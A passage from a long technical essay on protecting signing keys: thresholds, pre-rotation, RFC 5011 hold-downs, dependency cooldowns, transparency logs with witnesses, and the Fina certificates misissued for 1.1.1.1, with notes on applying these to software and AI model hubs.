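or about 0.12%. The first term covers the ten ways to lose exactly three keys, the second covers the five ways to lose four, and the last covers losing all five. A single key with the same 5% risk would be about 43 times as likely to fail.

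The 5% is invented, and Samuel and colleagues concede that the real probability is difficult to determine. The assumption of independence is more doubtful than the 5%, however. They warn that keys stored together are only as secure as a single key, and recommend using different types of key and generating them with different software. The table keeps the 5% risk and changes only what the keys have in common.

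| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets three or more keys |
|---|---|
| Five separate holders and devices | 0.12% |
| One person holds two keys, which a thief would get together | 0.7% |
| All five devices share a flaw, with a 1% chance that someone uses it to take every key | 1.1% |
| One person holds three keys, which a thief would get together | 5% |

Requiring three signatures out of five adds no protection if one person can reach three of the keys. This could easily happen in a small team, for instance if one administrator holds a key and also keeps the backups of two colleagues' keys. An organisation that advertises a three-of-five threshold should be able to state who can reach each key, including its backups.

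The protection also weakens over time if nobody notices the thefts. If the organisation keeps the same five keys for ten years, the chance that a thief has taken any particular one rises to about 40%, and the chance that a thief has at least three rises to about 32%. If it replaces all five each year, the chance that a thief gets at least three at any point in the ten years is about 1.2%, because keys from different years can't be combined to reach the threshold. This is a good reason to rotate root keys even when nobody suspects a theft.

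Raising the threshold makes theft harder, but it also makes the owner more likely to be locked out. Keys are lost when holders die, forget passphrases or break hardware. The owner can usually still sign with a stolen key, but nobody can sign with a lost one. If each key also has a 5% chance of being lost, the risks for five keys are as follows.

| Signatures required | Thief has enough keys | Owner has too few keys left |
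|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring three of five signatures balances the two risks only because the example makes theft and loss equally likely. Samuel and colleagues suggest that small projects can gain some protection from as few as two keys if both are required. Under the same assumptions, this reduces the risk of theft from 5% to 0.25% but raises the risk of a lockout from 5% to 9.75%. Requiring two of three signatures would be better for most projects, if they can find a third person, because the risks of theft and lockout are then each about 0.7%.

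### Committing to the next key in advance

A developer can also decide who may replace a key before anyone steals it. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019) describes a system for managing the keys behind digital identities. In its method, called pre-rotation, an owner first publishes a signing key in a signed record that also includes a hash of the next public key. The owner keeps both the next public key and its private key secret.

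The developer in the earlier example signs with key A and has key B in reserve. The record that introduces A contains the hash of B. When an intruder steals A, the developer publishes B, signs the change with it, and includes the hash of another new key for the next rotation. Anyone can compute the hash of B and see that it matches the one in the old record. The intruder can create key C, but its hash won't match that record. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Next Key Configuration Commitment* confirms that the newly revealed keys have to sign the rotation, so control of A is not enough to authorize it.

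Pre-rotation works because A signs files every day on a connected machine, while B signs nothing until the developer needs it. Offline root keys serve much the same purpose in TUF. Pre-rotation goes further by hiding even the public half of B from outsiders, so someone who discovered how to calculate secret keys from public ones could not use that method on B. *KERI V1.1* (2026), a specification from the Trust over IP organisation, includes a recovery procedure for a surprise attack by quantum computer. KERI also allows a set of next keys with a threshold, which reduces the risk that a single theft or loss defeats pre-rotation.

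Pre-rotation doesn't help if the thief steals B along with A, which is likely if the developer kept both on one server. The thief can then carry out a rotation that looks just like the owner's. If the developer loses B, nobody can rotate at all. Pre-rotation also does nothing about files the thief has already signed with A, which the developer still has to sort by date.

The commitment also has to come before the theft. A developer who has only A and learns that it may have been stolen can't add a hash of B, because the thief can use A to publish a different hash. WebOfTrust's *pre rotation* notes that the scheme assumes the private keys stay private until after the owner has issued the identity they control.

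Finally, users need the original key history. The Decentralized Identity Foundation explains that someone who steals an early key can forge a different history starting from that key. A user who kept a copy of the true history can spot the forgery, but a new user who receives only the forged one can't, and still has to find a first key to trust.

### Letting developers rotate their own keys

On a large model hub or software repository, most key changes happen far down the chain of delegations. Samuel and colleagues built a trial version of TUF for PyPI, the main repository of Python libraries, with a separate delegated role for each of more than 8,000 libraries. In basic TUF, a developer who wants to change a key has to ask whoever made the delegation to sign a new delegation. That person then has to decide whether the request is genuine, and an attacker who has broken into the developer's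 account may be able to make a convincing one.

Mehnert (2017), in *Key rotation (and explicit self-revocation)*, proposed letting the holders of a project's old keys authorize the new ones themselves, without any action by the person who delegated to the project. The idea became TUF Augmentation Proposal 8 (TAP 8). In Mehnert's example, Alice, Bob and Charlie run a project that requires two signatures. To add Dan, at least two of the original three sign a "rotate" file that lists all four keys and the new threshold. A client following the original delegation finds the rotate file, checks its signatures against the old keys, and then requires two of the four keys to sign the project's metadata.

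The draft also lets developers revoke a stolen key themselves, without waiting for the hub. A developer does this by transferring the key's authority back to the same key, or from key A to key B and back to A. Clients then treat every delegation into that loop as invalid. Teams can create a loop by accident. If Evelyn joins a team of four and later leaves, the other four would create one by going back to their former keys and threshold, so one of them has to change keys first. A loop in the root keys would disable the whole repository, with no way to recover.

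Mehnert's draft predicted no security impact, which seems too optimistic for a role with a single key. In basic TUF, someone who steals that key can sign the project's files but can't change who controls the project. Under the draft, the thief can also sign a rotate file that transfers control to a new key. Rotate files are permanent, so if the thief's arrives first, the developer can't replace it and has to ask the delegator for help. The thief can just as easily create a loop and disable the project. With a threshold of two or more, one stolen key isn't enough for either attack. TAP 8 is therefore much safer for teams that already share control than for people who work alone.

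In the discussion of the draft, Tony Arcieri argued instead for a directory that links each developer's name to that person's current keys, with delegations referring only to the name. Changing keys would then be simple, even for someone who had lost the old key. Justin Cappos, one of TUF's designers, asked what would stop a malicious directory from substituting another key. Arcieri answered "Nothing!" but thought that a company with a full-time security team might still do the job better than a small project could. A directory can help a developer whose key has been stolen, but everyone has to trust it. TAP 8 avoids that dependence but lets whoever holds enough of the old keys choose the new ones.

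Version 1 of The Update Framework (TUF) specification doesn't require clients to follow TAP 8, so a hub can't assume that every client will understand a rotate file. TUF lists a separate proposal for self-revocation, TAP 20.

### When the thief has all the keys

Samuel and colleagues concede that they can't protect clients from an attacker who has all the keys and can answer clients' requests. This is because a client has only its stored metadata, its clock and the messages it receives to go on. The attacker can sign anything the owner could and keep the owner's messages from arriving, so any rule that would accept the owner's next root version would also accept the attacker's. In TUF, the attacker needs only a threshold of root keys, which is enough to replace all the others.

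To fully succeed, the attacker needs both enough stolen keys and control of the route to the clients. If the owner still controls the repository and that route, it can publish a new root version, and each client that fetches it stops accepting the stolen keys. If the attacker controls the route but has too few keys, it can at worst cause delay. In intermediate cases, a hold-down can help by giving the owner time to get a warning to clients before they accept a new key.

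If an attacker has enough root keys to meet the signing threshold, the developer has to deliver a new root file by a route outside TUF. Even that may not be enough, because the TUF specification advises assuming that such an attacker has already installed malware and taken over the affected machines. A new root file doesn't remove the malware, and a machine that the attacker controls may not check the file correctly.

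## Waiting before a new key is accepted

Thresholds and pre-rotation make it harder for a thief to approve a replacement key. A hold-down makes users' software wait before accepting a new key, which gives the owner time to object. The domain name system, which turns names such as example.com into network addresses, has had such a rule since 2007.

### The 30-day rule

The domain name system is divided into zones, and each zone's owner can sign its records. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, check those signatures against trust anchors. *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007), an internet standard better known as RFC 5011, describes how a resolver can replace its trust anchors without an administrator's help.

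The owner publishes a key set, which is a list of the zone's public keys signed with at least one existing trust anchor. When a resolver finds a new key in a validly signed set, it does the following:

1. It starts a timer and records which keys signed the set.
2. It keeps fetching the key set. If it ever receives a validly signed set without the new key, it cancels the timer.
3. It also cancels the timer if it learns that the owner has revoked every key that vouched for the new one.
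4. After 30 days it fetches the set again, and accepts the new key if it is still there.

The wait is longer only if the key set's time to live (TTL), the period for which a resolver may reuse an answer, exceeds 30 days. The longest a resolver may go between checks is

max(1 hour, min(15 days, ½ × TTL, ½ × time left on the signature)).

With a TTL of one day and signatures that last ten days, the resolver checks at least every 12 hours, or about 60 times during the wait. Each key is always in one of six states.

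| State | What the resolver has seen | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet, or a new key that disappeared during the wait | No |
| AddPend | A new key whose timer is running | No |
| Valid | A key present in every valid set throughout the wait | Yes |
| Missing | An accepted key that the latest set leaves out | Yes |
| Revoked | A revocation signed with the key itself | No, permanently |
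| Removed | A revoked key that has been gone for 30 days | No |

A resolver keeps trusting a key that is missing from the published set, because otherwise a thief with one key could remove the others by publishing a set without them. To revoke a key, its holder must publish it with a revocation mark and sign the set with that same key, so both the thief and the owner can revoke only the keys they hold. Revocation takes effect as soon as a resolver receives it.

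### Keys A and B, with B stolen

Suppose a zone has two trust anchors, A and B, and a thief copies B. The thief generates a key C and uses B to sign a key set that includes C. If a resolver accepts C, the thief can keep forging records for that resolver after the owner has revoked B.

To get C accepted, the thief has to intercept the resolver's queries and answer them. Say this works for 20 days, and then one query gets through to the real zone. The genuine key set doesn't contain C, so the resolver cancels the timer and the thief has to start over. The owner doesn't have to notice anything, because the zone's routine answer is enough to cancel the timer. But the thief can keep trying until the owner revokes B.

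If the thief answers every query for the whole period, the resolver accepts C. The owner can't revoke C without its private key. If the genuine key set omits C, the resolver only classes it as missing, so an administrator has to delete it by hand. The thief may need far fewer than sixty interceptions in a row, because a thief who signs the key set also chooses its TTL and how long its signature lasts. Under the formula, long values extend the interval between queries to 15 days, so three false answers could be enough against a resolver that checks no more often than it must. StJohns concedes that the rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because a resolver "only knows what it sees".

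The outcome is much better if the owner notices the theft while A is still safe. The owner then publishes a key set, signed with both A and B, that revokes B and introduces a new key D. A resolver that receives it drops B at once and cancels C's timer, since only B had signed the key set that introduced C. Key A keeps the zone working during D's 30-day wait. StJohns recommends always having such a standby key, which can stay in a safe or be split among several people because it doesn't sign anything from day to day.

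Without A, the owner would face a risk whether they revoked B or kept it. If B were the zone's last trust anchor and was revoked, a resolver that saw the revocation would treat the zone as if it had never had one, and would accept its records unchecked unless the key of a higher zone covered them. The thief could revoke B as easily as the owner could. If the owner kept B and used it to introduce D, the thief could cancel D's timer by showing the resolver a key set without D. Whether the resolver accepted D would then depend on who could reach the resolver.

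Under RFC 5011, a thief needs only one key to propose a new one, so each extra key is another target. RFC 5011 is weaker than a threshold in this respect, but it is stronger in recovery because the owner needs only one key that hasn't been stolen.

### Why the owner has to wait longer than 30 days

StJohns's rule doesn't specify when the owner should stop signing with the old key. In *Security Considerations for RFC5011 Publishers*, Hardaker and Kumari (2018) asked five specialists how long an owner should wait, and all five gave an insecure answer. The common mistake is to assume that the hold-down alone is long enough.

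In the attack that Hardaker and Kumari describe, the attacker records a genuine key set and replays it to a resolver later, which doesn't require stealing a key. In their example, signatures last ten days and, for simplicity, the resolver checks every five days.

| Day | Event | Attacked resolver's timer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | The attacker records a key set that lists only the old key | Not started |
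| 0 | The owner adds the new key | Starts |
| 5 | The attacker replays the recording, whose signature is still valid | Cancelled |
| 10 | The recording has expired, and the resolver sees the new key again | Restarts |
| 30 | Other resolvers begin to accept the new key | 20 days |
| 36 | The owner starts signing with the new key alone | 26 days |

From day 36, the attacked resolver rejects every record in the zone until an administrator repairs it. The attacker has used the same rule that protects resolvers from key C to block the owner's own key.

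The owner therefore has to allow for the last moment at which a recording could still work. Hardaker and Kumari's minimum wait is

hold-down + remaining life of the old signatures + 2 × checking interval + allowance for failed queries.

One checking interval covers a resolver that asks just before the recording expires and must wait until its next check. The other covers slow clocks and lost queries. With a TTL of one day, the interval is half a day, so the total is 30 + 10 + ½ + ½ = 41 days before any allowance for failures. The draft gives both 43 and 42.5, but neither matches the sum of its terms. If a million resolvers need to retry and half of those remaining succeed on each attempt, only one would be left after about 20 attempts. The standard permits at most 2.4 hours between attempts with these settings, so the allowance for failures adds two days.

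For the root zone, at the top of the system, the same sum gives 53 days. Its operator planned to allow much longer, at least three months, in the rollover it completed in 2018.

Hardaker and Kumari's draft never became a standard. Its published history shows that in July 2018 it attracted too few comments for even rough consensus. It expired in January 2019, and the working group marked it dead on 22 January 2025. StJohns had objected that the mathematics was too complicated and added too little to be useful. That objection may explain why the draft stalled, but it does not address the replay attack. An owner who waits only 30 days is still exposed to that attack.

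### The condition for a useful delay

Delaying acceptance of a false key protects a verifier only if

time to detect the false key + time to deliver a warning < delay,

and the warning actually reaches that verifier. Both times count from the moment the verifier starts its timer. If the owner takes 12 days to discover key C, one day to publish the revocation, and half a day to reach the resolvers, a 30-day delay leaves plenty of time. A seven-day delay would be useless.

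If the thief has cut off a resolver, a warning can't reach it until the isolation ends. A longer delay may be worthwhile because it forces the thief to maintain the isolation for longer, but it doesn't get the warning through. Detection can also fail. If the thief shows C to only one resolver, the owner won't find it by inspecting the real zone, even every day. Monitors therefore have to compare what different verifiers receive.

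### Minimum ages for software packages

Software registries usually offer the same files to everyone, so one observer can discover a bad release on behalf of all users. A minimum release age, often called a cooldown, takes advantage of this by making the installing program ignore any version that the registry published less than, say, seven days ago. If someone discovers malware during that time, the registry removes the version, and users who are still waiting never install it. The two infected OpenAI devices in the TanStack case lacked this setting.

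Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, traces much of the recent interest to a November 2025 blog post by William Woodruff, who examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. According to Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of them had windows of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have stopped most of the damage. Woodruff put the reduction in exposure at 80–90%.

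Recent windows are often much shorter. The times below come from AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* and GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.

| Attacked package | Time available to users | Date |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack | 30 minutes | May 2026 |
| Bitwarden CLI | 93 minutes | April 2026 |
| chalk and debug | About 2 hours | September 2025 |
| axios | 2–3 hours | March 2026 |
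| Nx | 4–5 hours | August 2025 |
| node-ipc | Under 24 hours | May 2026 |

A one-day wait would have blocked all six. AWS adds that several recent malicious releases carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements about how a package was built. A minimum age for releases would have stopped these attacks even though signature checks did not. Even a few hours of exposure matters because many programs update automatically. AWS cites a 2026 finding by the monitoring company Datadog that 54% of JavaScript applications install at least one package within a day of its release.

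The results are less impressive over a wider range of attacks. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* covers 21 well-known incidents from 2018 to 2026. By its count, a seven-day wait would have blocked 11, shortened two and not helped with the other eight. Five of those eight, such as the break-in at the software company SolarWinds, didn't involve a malicious package release. Without those five, the wait would have blocked 11 of 16.

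One of the 11, the March 2026 attack on the security scanner Trivy, is doubtful. The attacker redirected existing version labels to malicious code, according to *Dependency cooldowns*, an article on the recent attacks. Software that checks the date of the original version would treat the malicious code as an old release and accept it. A minimum age works only if the contents of a version can't change after publication and the registry's dates are accurate.

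All these counts also leave out attacks that nobody has discovered, so the true share that a wait would stop is probably lower.

There is no agreement on the best length. In July 2026 GitHub gave Dependabot, its program for proposing package updates, a default wait of three days. Tassio (2026) recommended eight days in a conference talk on how quickly people have detected malware in JavaScript packages. Xygeni's *Risky Business* gives some support for the longer wait, because the harmful versions in one group of 31 malicious packages stayed up for a median of about 73 hours, so at least half would have still been available after three days. Even eight days might have been too short for the sabotage of node-ipc in March 2022, which took eight days to detect according to JFrog's *N-Day Hijack*. A wait of this length would not have prevented the backdoor in the compression program XZ Utils,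 which came from someone who had spent years earning trust as a maintainer.

Before GitHub introduced its default, most projects that set a delay chose a week. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted the delay feature. Seven days accounted for 64% of the general delays still in use. One further project had misnamed the setting in its configuration file, so its delay had no effect. Rust's package manager will also offer an optional wait, according to *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026).

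Nearly everything a waiting period holds back is harmless. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company-wide seven-day rule that refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. All the ones Jurković checked were normal releases.

### If everybody waits

One objection to waiting is that it works only because other people don't wait. In April 2026, Paterson's *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argued that people who update immediately become unwitting testers for everyone else. They get hacked, somebody notices, and the registry removes the package before more cautious users install it. If everyone waited a week, the first victims would appear a week later.

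Whether a waiting period helps depends on how attacks are detected. If an attack is discovered only after it harms someone, making every user wait delays detection by the same amount and protects nobody. If scanners examine each release when it is published, waiting doesn't delay detection, so it can protect users.

Woodruff replies that security companies have a commercial reason to find malware before it reaches customers. In the forum thread that carlana started about Paterson's essay, he pointed out that scanning firms had detected the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, a library for calling AI models. The attacks did have victims, but the firms hadn't relied on them to find the malware. He also considers universal adoption unrealistic because some people will always want the newest version.

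Woodruff's argument is more convincing for malware that a scanner can recognise, but Paterson's objection is stronger for attacks that show up only in use. *patch fast let it bake* recounts that a Microsoft engineer discovered the XZ backdoor by investigating a half-second delay in logging in. No one would have noticed the delay without running the new version. Attackers can also write malware that stays dormant until the usual wait is over.

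Paterson would rather have the registry hold every release in a public queue before distributing it. Scanners and volunteers could examine the release while it waited, and the registry would notify the package's maintainers about it. A maintainer who had not made the release would know at once that someone had stolen the publishing credentials. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better, but thinks it would be hard to take instant publication away from developers who are used to it.

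This kind of queue would suit model weights better than a wait that relies on scanners. A scanner can look for malicious instructions in a package's code, but nobody can spot a backdoor by reading billions of numbers, so detection might take longer than any practical delay. A developer can still recognise within minutes that a version in the queue isn't its own. That helps against a thief who publishes under the developer's name, but not if someone altered the weights before the developer released them.

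### Time-locked vaults

Some cryptocurrency owners combine notice of this sort with a separate key that can stop the transaction. In a time-locked vault, the everyday spending key can only start a transfer, which the network holds for a fixed time, perhaps two days. During that time, a recovery key, which the owner normally keeps offline, can cancel the transfer and send the money to a safe address chosen in advance. If a thief uses a stolen spending key, the owner has until the hold ends to notice the transfer and get the cancellation recorded.

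A delay is useful under the same condition as before, but a vault makes that condition easier to meet. The pending transfer is on a public ledger, so the thief can't show it only to the victim. The recovery key can also cancel the transfer directly, whereas under RFC 5011 the owner can't revoke C and has to cancel it indirectly by revoking B before the 30 days are up.

A vault still fails if nobody checks the ledger for two days, or if the thief can keep the cancellation off it until the waiting period ends. A thief who steals the recovery key can also cancel the owner's payments, but can do no more than block them if the safe address was fixed in advance. A model hub could similarly announce a change of signing key, hold it for a week and let the developer cancel it with an offline key.

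### When a fix is urgent

Waiting also delays genuine fixes. Once a developer publishes a security fix, attackers can study the change to find the flaw, and users who are still waiting remain exposed. *patch fast let it bake* cites figures from the security firm Mandiant in which the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to about five in 2023. At the 2023 average, a seven-day wait would have been too long. One reader of Brockmeier's article commented that language models make it easier than ever to turn a fix into an attack.

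Other readers thought this overstated the urgency. They argued that many flaws don't matter in a particular setup because something else blocks the attack, and that attackers rarely attack every vulnerable site on the first day. Their argument is reasonable for an obscure internal tool but much less so for a web browser or a public website, and most users can't tell which fixes they need.

The usual answer is to make an exception for urgent fixes. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) exempts security updates from the three-day wait. Sonatype, which sells a competing form of protection, objects in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* that a wait doesn't distinguish an urgent fix from a malicious release. An exception has to make that distinction, and it can't rely on a label from whoever publishes the release. *A Difference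 Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen publishing credentials. In six the attacker had only a publishing token, but in the other six the attacker had the maintainer's whole registry account and could presumably have marked a release as urgent too.

It is safer to require an outside advisory that names the exact version containing the fix. Readers of Brockmeier's article debated even this, because anyone can report a vulnerability. An attacker may not want the attention a report brings, though.

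AWS's two sample scripts look for installed packages with known flaws and lift the wait for those packages alone. The script for Python then installs a version that the advisory lists as fixed, while the one for JavaScript installs the latest version. If a thief has just published a malicious release of a package with a known flaw, the JavaScript script will install that release immediately. AWS presents the scripts as demonstrations and advises reviewing packages before using them in automated systems.

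With signing keys, the owner can avoid most of this conflict by creating a standby key in advance. RFC 5011 delays only the acceptance of new keys, so the owner can withdraw a stolen key at once, and a standby key that has already completed the 30-day wait can replace it immediately. An owner who creates the replacement only after the theft must either leave the stolen key in use for at least another month or ask every resolver's administrator to install the new key by hand.

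## Detecting the use of a stolen key

A waiting period helps only if somebody notices the false key before the period ends. Copying a key may leave no trace, so most detection systems look for what the thief does next. These systems make signatures or certificates visible to the key's owner, who checks for any that the owner did not make.

### How a transparency log works

Signatures are usually recorded in a public, append-only transparency log. In an ordinary database, an insider or intruder could remove the incriminating entry. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains that a transparency log makes any such change detectable.

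The operator builds a Merkle tree by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies one prefix for entries and another for pairs, added before hashing, so that nobody can pass off an intermediate hash as an entry.

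Suppose a log has eight entries, and a user who has entry 4 wants proof that the log includes it. The operator sends three hashes.

1. The user combines the hash of entry 3 with the hash of entry 4.
2. The user combines the result with the hash that covers entries 1 and 2.
3. The user combines that result with the hash that covers entries 5 to 8.

If the final result equals the signed root, entry 4 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof, and it grows by one hash each time the log doubles. A billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so a proof for a log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 960 bytes, which a developer can easily send with a file.

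A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. If a user saved the root when the log had four entries and it now has eight, the operator sends the hash that covers entries 5 to 8, which must give the new root when combined with the saved one. If the operator had altered entry 2, the result would not match the new root. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but at most 31 for a billion entries.

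### Comparing the log with the owner's records

Neither proof shows that an entry is legitimate. A thief can log a signature as easily as the owner can, so somebody has to read the log. A monitor is a program that fetches each new root, checks that it is consistent with the last one, reads the new entries and picks out those that name the owner's key. The owner then compares those entries with its own records.

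Suppose a developer's records show releases on 3 and 17 November, but the log has a third entry under the same key, dated 20 November. The developer now knows that somebody else can use the key, and the entry gives the hash of the bad file. The theft happened no later than 20 November, but the thief may have held the key for months before then.

Sigstore, the signing service, runs a log called Rekor. Many of its users have no long-lived signing key to steal. They log in and receive a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign something, so a thief has to take over the login or the automated build process. Each Rekor entry records details such as the code repository and the workflow that signed, and the monitor searches the log for them. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the same arrangement for AI models, partly so that a rogue insider can't secretly release one under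 the company's name.

Sigstore's monitoring program checks Rekor for consistency and searches it for identities the user has chosen. The program's documentation, Sigstore's *rekor-monitor* (2024), recommends running it every hour. An hour is short compared with a 30-day hold-down, but the malicious TanStack packages were available for only 30 minutes, so an hourly monitor might well have reported them only after the registry had removed them.

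Running a monitor also takes some work. Trail of Bits prepared a version that anyone with a GitHub repository can use, but in December 2025 a service that emails owners about new entries was only a proposed next step. Go package authors already had such a service, called GopherWatch. The second version of Rekor, which opened for general use in October 2025, has no search index. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, a separate index that users can verify will replace the old one. Until then, an owner who wants to find its own entries has to run a monitor or rely on somebody else's.

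### When a log shows two histories

A dishonest operator can keep two trees, showing the victim one that includes the thief's entry and the owner's monitor one that leaves it out. Each tree passes both kinds of proof because each is consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that, without some further mechanism, users have to trust the log's operator.

The main remedy is a witness, an independent server that stores the last root it signed for a log. When the operator submits a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs the root only if the proof is correct. An honest witness that has signed one history therefore can't later sign a conflicting one. Witnesses don't evaluate the log's entries, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* points out, so they can't replace monitors.

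The number of signatures a user should require follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose there are M witnesses, f of them dishonest, and a user accepts a root that N of them have signed. Two histories need 2N signatures. Each honest witness can supply one and each dishonest witness can supply two, which makes M + f in total. The operator can therefore maintain both histories only if

f ≥ 2N − M.

With five witnesses, this gives the following.

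| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for two histories | Witnesses that can be offline before logging stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

A threshold of two out of five witnesses is useless, because the operator can show one history to two honest witnesses and a different history to two others. A threshold of three out of five fails if a single witness signs both histories.

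As with root keys, having many witnesses adds little assurance if they are not independent. transparency.dev describes 15 small devices kept by custodians, but one team, Google's TrustFabric, operates the system and is responsible for all of them. A bad software update could affect every device, so a user would be unwise to count them as 15 separate witnesses. Other organisations have begun to help. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* and IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describe working witnesses, though these are staging or test services. In 2026 TrustFabric was still preparing its production witness, according to transparency.dev, and Sigstore had promised to build witnessing into Rekor "soon".

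The user's software also has to count logs correctly. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a Sigstore library that could count one log several times, so a single compromised log could satisfy a rule that required more than one. OSV's *GO-2026-5952* (2026) dates the public notice to 17 July 2026. Version 1.2.0 of the library fixes the flaw.

### Making a log entry compulsory

A thief who can choose whether to log a signature will not log it. Sigsum, a project that designs signature logs, considers its system secure if a monitor can discover every signature that a user would accept. A log that records only some of these signatures fails this test, even if its operator is honest. Apple's notarization records had this weakness in the OpenAI cases.

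In Sigsum's design, the user's software rejects any file that doesn't come with an inclusion proof and enough witness signatures. The developer collects these in advance and sends them with the file, so the user never has to contact the log. Waiting for the witnesses takes at most five to ten minutes, which hardly matters for a software release or a set of weights.

Browsers enforce Certificate Transparency, the system of logs for website certificates, more strictly than other programs do. The system began after an intruder broke into the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar in 2011 and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises to include it in at least two logs. A promise is weaker than an inclusion proof, because a log's operator can sign one and then leave the certificate out. Demanding the proof later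 can expose the operator, but only after the browser has accepted the certificate. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, notes that in newer log systems the user's software checks the inclusion proof itself.

Google plans to close this gap in its Chrome browser. Certificate authorities currently sign a certificate before logging it. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order. The authority adds the certificate's details to its own log, other parties check the log and sign its state, and the website receives a certificate made from the entry, an inclusion proof and those signatures. Google plans for the first public certificates of this kind to appear in early 2027, with more authorities to follow later that year (*Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS*, 2026). Clements invited organisations to apply from July 2026 to supply test signers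 (*Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, 2026).

| User's software | What it requires | What a thief needs to stay out of the monitors' sight |
|---|---|---|
| Most DNS programs | A valid certificate | Only to avoid logging it |
| Browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency | Signed promises from two logs | Two dishonest or compromised logs |
| Sigsum | Inclusion proof and witness signatures | A dishonest log and enough dishonest witnesses |
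| Merkle Tree Certificates | Inclusion proof and signatures on the authority's log | A dishonest authority and enough dishonest signers |

Logs also differ in what they record. Certificate Transparency records certificates, so it reveals misuse of a certificate authority's key. But a thief who copies a website's own key can use the site's existing certificate, and no new entry appears. Sigsum and Rekor record individual signatures, which makes them better suited to detecting the use of a stolen software or model signing key.

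### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public DNS resolver at 1.1.1.1. Programs that encrypt their queries check that the server has a valid certificate for that address. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission (Cloudflare, *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1*, 2025).

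| Valid from | Revoked | Time before revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | 18 February 2024 | 32 minutes |
| 25 September 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 42 days |
| 4 October 2024 | 4 October 2024 | 1 minute |
| 4 October 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 33 days |
| 15 October 2024 | 6 November 2024 | 22 days |
| 2 November 2024 | 2 November 2024 | 3 minutes |
| 5 March 2025 | 5 March 2025 | 1 minute |
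| 24 May 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 102 days |
| 28 June 2025 | 18 July 2025 | 19 days |
| 18 July 2025 | 18 July 2025 | 4 minutes |
| 18 July 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 48 days |
| 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 days |

Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and that somebody had entered the wrong address. On the morning of 18 July, it revoked one certificate, issued another, revoked that one four minutes later and issued a third, which fits that explanation because it looks like someone testing by hand. But Fina had also revoked three of the certificates within five minutes in November 2024, so somebody there may have known about the problem ten months before it became public.

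To exploit a certificate, an attacker would have needed its private key, a victim whose software trusted Fina, and a position from which to intercept the victim's traffic. Microsoft and an EU trust service provider trusted Fina, but Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not trust it by default. Fina said that the private keys never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare couldn't verify this. Cloudflare searched internet routing records and found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic for 1.1.1.1. It would probably not have seen an attacker directly between a user and the resolver.

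Fina's certificates were in public logs, where anyone could have found them, but Cloudflare's monitoring failed, even though the company operates logs and runs a monitor for its customers. That monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Cloudflare also had too little filtering to handle the volume of alerts about its own names, so it had not turned on alerts for all its domains. It acknowledged that it should have caught the certificates earlier.

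Outsiders were the first to notice a suspicious certificate, and a post about it appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received private reports on 2 and 3 September and misjudged both. It finally responded to a public mailing-list message on 3 September, about 31 hours after the first private report. That day, Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) publicly noted that three certificates were still valid. Microsoft began blocking them that evening, and Fina revoked them the next morning.

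Cloudflare was also lucky that the certificates were logged. Most DNS programs don't require a certificate to be in a log, so a hostile certificate authority could have left them out, and no log monitor could have found them.

Cloudflare later reduced the number of routine alerts its monitor sends. Yang and Nakarikanti report in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that the monitor covers more than 650,000 customer domains and that a certificate may renew about six times a year. If every domain had one certificate that renewed that often, the monitor would send nearly four million routine alerts a year. One customer had stopped reading the alerts and turned them off. The monitor now stays silent if Cloudflare generated the public key in the certificate, on the assumption that only Cloudflare has the matching private key. This is sensible for routine renewals, but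 if someone stole that private key and obtained a new certificate for the same key, the monitor would not send an alert.

### Keys that reveal a second holder

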